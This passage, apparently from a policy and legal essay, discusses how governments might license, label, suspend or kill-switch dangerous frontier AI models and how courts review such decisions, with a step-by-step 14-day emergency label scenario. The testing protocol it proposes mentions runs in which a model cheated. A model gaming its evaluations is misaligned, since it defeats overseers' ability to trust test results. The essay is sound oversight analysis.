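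The reversal can count in the board's favour, since its members changed their minds when they got better information. But the first decision rested on manuscripts that left an important fact unclear, and the vote on Fouchier's paper would have been a tie if three members had switched sides. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication, complained afterwards that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting and that the board had heard from people with an interest in the outcome. The people best able to advise on such a specialised technical question often do the same kind of research.

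The board took more than three months to reverse itself. That delay was tolerable for a scientific paper, which doesn't lose its value in a year, but it would take up much of an AI model's commercial life. A panel would therefore work better for setting the threshold than for judging each model.

### Developers and the case against licensing

Trump prefers to leave most decisions with the companies, as the September accord does. OpenAI's handling of Astra is good evidence that a developer can act quickly against its own commercial interest. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, argues in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. That weakens the developers' claim to know best, though outsiders understand the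 models even less.

Others oppose a government veto because they expect it to benefit large companies. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, made that argument by comparing the plan to drug companies designing approval rules so costly that generic rivals never reach the market.

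Anthropic's thresholds address part of this objection. Its framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below those limits could release a model without any of this testing. But the exemption could also leave out capable models, because some fall below the computing limit, as DeepSeek-V3 apparently did. Anthropic concedes that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capability.

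The objection is stronger for companies that publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so regulators would have good reason to demand more evidence before an open release. The extra cost would fall on the companies whose products compete with Anthropic's on price and openness.

Licensing can also slow defenders. OpenAI made this complaint about GPT-5.6 in June, and under Gottheimer's bill the wait could reach 60 days. Giving selected defenders early access reduces the harm, but then officials or developers decide which banks and hospitals get protection first.

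### Congress and the bills pending in late 2026

Three days after Lutnick's letter, Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington is going to treat models as security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress must create "a proper framework with meaningful standards and a defined process". He objected that the government had imposed the June controls through a "standardless" letter based on disputed facts, but he did not say who should decide or commit himself to licensing. Congress is too slow and has too few technical staff to judge each model, but it can pass a law that defines the dangerous capability, chooses who tests for it and sets the procedure, which would give judges a text to interpret.

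*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or help the industry. One of them, the China FIREWALL Act, would have Congress itself decide which models are security-sensitive. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices, so the restriction would depend on where a model came from rather than on what it can do.

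The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House*, 2026). The department would avoid most disputes over test scores because it would not have to predict what a model might do, but it could act only after something had gone wrong.

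The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the previous year, so it would exclude a new model unless officials treated it as part of an older system. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

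The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would affect the auditor laws most. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do, but no revised bill text had appeared by 26 November.

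Developers can satisfy Illinois's statute by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still override that condition.

The November elections improved the prospects for regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' authority. Trump would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)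 describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any pending bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

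## Proposals for how courts and regulators should review a label

A judge with no technical training may have to review a security label, whoever issues it. American judges argued about how such a judge should review technical decisions in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, under its power to act against additives that "will endanger the public health or welfare". The evidence was incomplete, and scientists elsewhere in the government had criticised it. A panel of the D.C. Circuit threw the rules out, but the full court restored them by five votes to four, and later research on lead vindicated the agency.

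Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, both in the majority, agreed that the panel had wrongly substituted its own scientific judgment for the agency's, but disagreed about what judges should do instead.

Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to insist on good procedure, so that critics could expose an agency's mistakes before the case reached a judge. Leventhal answered that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He thought judges should learn enough about the subject to follow the agency's reasoning, and then uphold any rational decision even if they would have decided differently. He preferred no review to "a charade that gives the imprimatur without the substance".

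In a dispute over a simulated cyberattack, a judge following Bazelon would ask whether the agency had shown the developer its results and answered the developer's objections. A judge following Leventhal would also ask why ten attempts were enough and whether anyone was defending the network. Leventhal's approach should catch more mistakes, but it takes longer and needs a record that the judge can understand.

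According to a D.C. Bar article, Bazelon's approach would have let courts require extra procedures such as cross-examination. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that courts generally cannot require procedures beyond those in the statutes. A judge therefore can't order a new test of a model just because she thinks it would help. Most of the reforms discussed below would need an act of Congress or an agency willing to adopt them.

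Agencies that want judges to defer to them on scientific questions usually cite the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Court upheld the assumption. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

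The rest of her opinion is less helpful to an agency defending an AI label. She distinguished such predictions from "simple findings of fact", and a model's pass rate is closer to a finding of fact. She also relied on the Commission's openness. It had described how water might reach the waste, pointed readers to public staff studies, and offset its optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one elsewhere in the same table. An agency that classifies its benchmark and gives no margin of error has done nothing comparable. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, sees a further difficulty in constitutional cases, where courts are supposed to examine the government's reasons closely even when they are scientific.

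### When to doubt the official reason

Courts defer to officials' expertise on the assumption that the officials are giving their real reasons. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, a Just Security article about the Pentagon's label for Anthropic, proposes a way to decide when a court should doubt that assumption. The article tries to reconcile two Supreme Court rulings made a year apart.

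In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), challengers said that the security reasons for a ban on travellers from certain countries were a cover for hostility to Muslims. The Court asked only whether the ban was plausibly related to its stated purpose, and upheld it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court compared that explanation with the record, found that it seemed "contrived", and refused to let the decision stand.

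Neither ruling settles what courts should do when officials may be using a security power as a pretext for punishment. The article proposes that courts defer to operational judgments, such as whether the military can rely on Claude, and apply the census ruling to legal sanctions. Courts would also ask whether the stated risk matches the consequence and whether the record supports the stated reason.

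Separating the security measure from the sanction works well in the Pentagon's case, because the military could have stopped using Claude without labelling its maker. It works less well for a label on a model. When Commerce barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the same restriction was both the security measure and the sanction, so a court could not separate them. A court reviewing that order could more usefully ask whether the risk matched the consequence, because the order also covered Mythos 5.

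The main objection is that judges are bad at assessing motive in security matters. Evidence that the stated reason was honest may be classified, and several officials with different motives may have contributed to one decision. Justice Thomas warned in his dissent in the census case that political opponents can always accuse the executive of bad faith. The two Anthropic rulings give the objection some support, because Judge Lin found retaliation while the D.C. Circuit accepted the security explanation.

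Just Security replies that a court can compare a stated reason with the record without weighing any intelligence. That is right, but the method mostly works against careless officials. According to McPherson, evidence of pretext tends to be an unexplained departure from past practice, an inconsistent record or officials' own public statements. In a January 2026 immigration case, Judge Mendoza of the Ninth Circuit said evidence of bad faith was easy to find because the decision-makers had not known to keep the "quiet part" quiet. An official who posts nothing and has a careful memo written would usually survive this review.

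### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

A judge can sometimes reject a label without ruling on motive. The Pentagon added the phone maker Xiaomi to its list of Chinese military companies on 14 January 2021. According to Morrison Foerster (2021), a ban on Americans buying its securities would begin 60 days later. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the designation in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) on 12 March, three days before the ban was due to start.

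The Pentagon's entire explanation was a two-page memo that misquoted the statute. It cited two facts from Xiaomi's annual report, that the company was investing in 5G and AI and that its chief executive had won a state award for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Xiaomi showed that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the heads of an infant-formula company and a chilli-sauce brand. Contreras gave the Pentagon the heightened deference that courts apply in security cases and still found the evidence inadequate. He noted that the same reasoning would cover any Chinese company whose technology also had military uses. The Pentagon dropped the designation that May.

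Contreras could reach this result without understanding telecommunications engineering, because it was enough to know that competing phones also had 5G and AI features.

Later challengers have found it harder to win. The list now rests on a newer statute that also covers "military-civil fusion" contributors, a broad category that includes companies receiving certain kinds of state help. In 2025, judges in the same court upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors, and DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones. White & Case told clients in *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* that litigation remained a "viable but narrow pathway".

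In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided in August, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed the DJI ruling. Judge Garcia's opinion shows that the Pentagon needs little evidence. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, and a news article said that such centres receive tax breaks and subsidies. The court let the Pentagon infer that DJI was receiving them. DJI denied this only in its lawyers' brief, which is not evidence.

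DJI's complaint about the lack of advance notice also failed, because DJI had not established a protected interest. It argued that the label had shut it out of its trade, but it still led the world market, and it forfeited the argument that automatic exclusion from government contracts was enough. Four days later the same court held that Hesai was entitled to notice, so Hesai must have established such an interest.

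DJI won on one point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon had to find that the company contributes to the Chinese defence industry. The public version of the Pentagon's report had a section with that heading, but officials had redacted all the text under it. The trial judge upheld the finding without reading the classified version, using facts from other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers.

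Garcia held that this broke the rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), under which a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The redacted reason might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers cited. He sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified report and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to it.

The *Chenery* rule would also protect an AI developer. Suppose an agency labels a model based on one secret test, the test turns out to be faulty, and government lawyers then defend the label with public benchmark scores. The scores might justify a label, but the agency would have to make that decision itself.

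DJI remains on the list despite its victory. In June 2026, while the appeal was pending, the Pentagon published a new list that included DJI for partly new reasons. The court refused to treat the old dispute as moot on the record before it, in part because each annual listing might separately damage the company's reputation. The new list states a justification for each company, which Congress has required since 2024. Judges and Congress have made the Pentagon explain its decisions better, though DJI still disputes the explanation.

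### Evidence the challenger cannot see

Ralls, the company ordered to sell its wind farms, won access to the unclassified evidence even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) held that such a bar blocks constitutional claims only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress intended it to. An AI developer could argue that the same rule applies to the export-control statute, which exempts Commerce from the usual judicial review.

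When the case returned to the trial court, the judge ordered the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases, to hand over its unclassified findings and accept a written rebuttal. The Committee then had to send the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government produced a large amount of evidence and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents. The government evidently could have shared most of this material from the start.

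An analysis on JD Supra called the ruling narrow because it gave Ralls a chance to reply but no power to challenge the final decision. Ralls also had a property right to defend, since it had already bought the wind farms. A developer whose model is on the market can make a similar claim, but a developer still awaiting permission to launch may have a weaker one.

*Ralls* does not help a challenger whose dispute depends on classified evidence, such as the tasks in an NSA benchmark. Courts have several ways to handle such disputes.

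A judge can require an unclassified summary. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows a summary to replace a classified document if it leaves the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence. For an AI test, a summary could give the number of attempts, the number of successes, the kind of target and whether the safeguards were on. That would let the developer argue about sample size and realism. It would not help the developer identify a broken task, because the developer would never see the tasks.

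The developer's lawyers could get clearances and read the evidence if they agreed not to discuss it with their client. Lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have worked this way. SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case* reports that Justice Gorsuch said at oral argument that American allies often "read in" opposing counsel. Britain uses special advocates, who generally may not take instructions from the person they represent after seeing the secret material. Few lawyers can tell whether a simulated network is realistic, so a developer would also need a cleared engineer. The engineer would then have to keep what she learned out of her work on the company's next model.

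If the records are very long, a judge can appoint a special master, an outsider who studies them and reports back. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit let a trial judge use one to sort thousands of pages of Pentagon documents about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The logs of a few dozen simulated attacks could be just as long. But the master works for the judge, and the developer still can't respond to records it hasn't read.

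A court can also decline to use the secret evidence. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting the app unless its American operation was separated from Chinese control. The justices ruled a week after hearing argument and relied only on the public record, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025). Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". Bloomberg Law's *Gorsuch in TikTok Opinion Calls for Action on Secret Evidence* reports that he asked Congress or the judiciary's rules committee to address the problem.

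*TikTok* was an easy case for this approach because the government won without its secret evidence. If the public record had fallen short, the justices would have had to read the secret evidence or strike down a law it might have justified. In the DJI case, the trial judge also left the classified evidence unread, but he upheld the finding that depended on it. Ignoring secret evidence protects a challenger only if the court judges the label on the remaining evidence.

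### Reforms of the review process

The least burdensome reform would require a written finding, with the test protocol attached, before a label takes effect. The finding would identify the exact version of the model, quote the legal definition and explain how the test result meets it. The protocol would list the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing limit, the state of the safeguards and how runs in which the model cheated were treated. The agency could put the tasks themselves in a classified annex. Under *Chenery*, its lawyers could not later defend the label in court with a reason the finding did not give. An agency that has run a test already has a protocol, so the requirement should add little delay in an emergency, though officials may object that there is no time for paperwork.

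An independent laboratory would check the score by running the agency's tasks on the developer's model again. It would need access to both the tasks and the model without either leaking. Neither the agency nor the developer should choose the laboratory. A re-test would provide no evidence about who might misuse the model, so officials would still have to defend that forecast separately.

Federal judges can already appoint their own experts but seldom do. In 1996 the judge handling thousands of American lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to advise on whether the implants caused disease, and they reported two years later. Experts advising on a classified AI test would also need security clearances, so courts could draw on a standing pool of specialists who already have them. *Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law-review article, argues that handing technical questions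 to special institutions has a more basic problem, because any standard of proof mixes technical judgments with ethical choices. An expert can estimate how often a model succeeds, but deciding how much doubt should keep it off the market is an ethical choice.

A quick hearing after an emergency order would let officials act first without leaving them unchecked for long. Similarly, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Courts can move quickly. Contreras ruled 23 days after Xiaomi asked for an injunction, but even at that pace, a ruling on Commerce's Fable 5 order would have come after the order ended, since it lasted only 18 days.

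Automatic expiry would require an agency to reconsider the label on a model that rivals had since overtaken. But agencies can end up renewing labels routinely, as with secrecy orders on inventions. Expiry can also end a lawsuit before the judge rules. A good statute would let the reviewer finish the case after the label expired and forbid a second emergency label based on the same evidence.

The declassification panel's decisions suggest that cleared officials from several agencies will overrule one of their own, but the panel has a backlog of more than 1,200 cases. An appeals panel for AI labels would need full-time staff, a deadline and the power to lift a label as well as declassify the evidence for it. Alternatively, Congress could create a specialised court, a possibility that Leventhal mentioned in *Ethyl*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has judges who handle secret evidence,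 but it usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outsiders to present other arguments in significant cases. A small tribunal that sees the same agency's lawyers every month may also come to trust them too much.

### A 14-day emergency label, step by step

Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Department suspend a model for 14 days if the model, with its safeguards off, can take over a defended industrial network in at least half of its attempts. A three-member panel with security clearances can end or extend the suspension. Government testers record seven takeovers in ten attempts, and Commerce issues the label.

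| Day | Step | Evidence due | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The label takes effect | Written finding, protocol and test result, with the tasks in a classified annex | The finding only repeats the statute, or the testers used an old version of the model |
| 1 | Commerce discloses its evidence | Unclassified record for the developer; annex for its cleared lawyer and engineer | The developer employs nobody with a clearance |
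| 3 | The developer replies | Its own tests and logs, and objections to the protocol | It defends its safeguards, which the statute ignores |
| 3–8 | A laboratory chosen by the panel repeats the test | Results of 40 attempts | The laboratory can't get the tasks, the model or enough computing power in time |
| 10 | The panel holds a hearing | Expert testimony, the laboratory's report and any intelligence about likely attackers | Commerce produces the decisive intelligence too late for anyone to answer it |
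| 12 | The panel decides | Written reasons, with a public summary | The panel relies on a reason Commerce never gave |
| 14 | The label ends unless the panel has extended it | A new finding to support any extension | Commerce issues another label on the same evidence |

The re-test takes the longest. If each attempt takes a day of computing, the laboratory must run eight at a time to finish 40 in five days. If it records 12 takeovers, a rate of 30%, the 95% interval is about 17% to 47%, which is below the threshold.

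Commerce asks the panel to add its own ten attempts. The combined result is 19 out of 50, or 38%, with an interval of about 25% to 53%, which no longer rules out a true rate of 50%. If the developer must prove that its model is below the threshold, it wins on the re-test alone but loses on the combined figures. If Commerce has the burden of proof, Commerce loses either way.

The re-test score alone is a fairer measure than a total that includes the original score. Commerce issues labels only after high scores, and some high scores are lucky, so including them biases the total upwards. Congress should set both this rule and the burden of proof in advance, because by day 10 each side will know which rule it prefers.

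Commerce might also tell the panel that a foreign intelligence service is trying to get access to the model, and that an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time only has to keep trying. Even if both points were true, the panel would still have to end the suspension, because the statute sets the threshold at half. If Congress had instead written "poses an unacceptable risk", the same evidence might support an extension, and it would be much harder for a court to overturn the panel's decision.

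The two sides could also settle on day 11, with the developer promising better monitoring and Commerce withdrawing the label. Both might prefer that to a ruling, as Anthropic and Commerce apparently did in June. The next developer would then learn nothing about how the panel interprets the threshold unless the statute required Commerce to publish its finding and the settlement terms.
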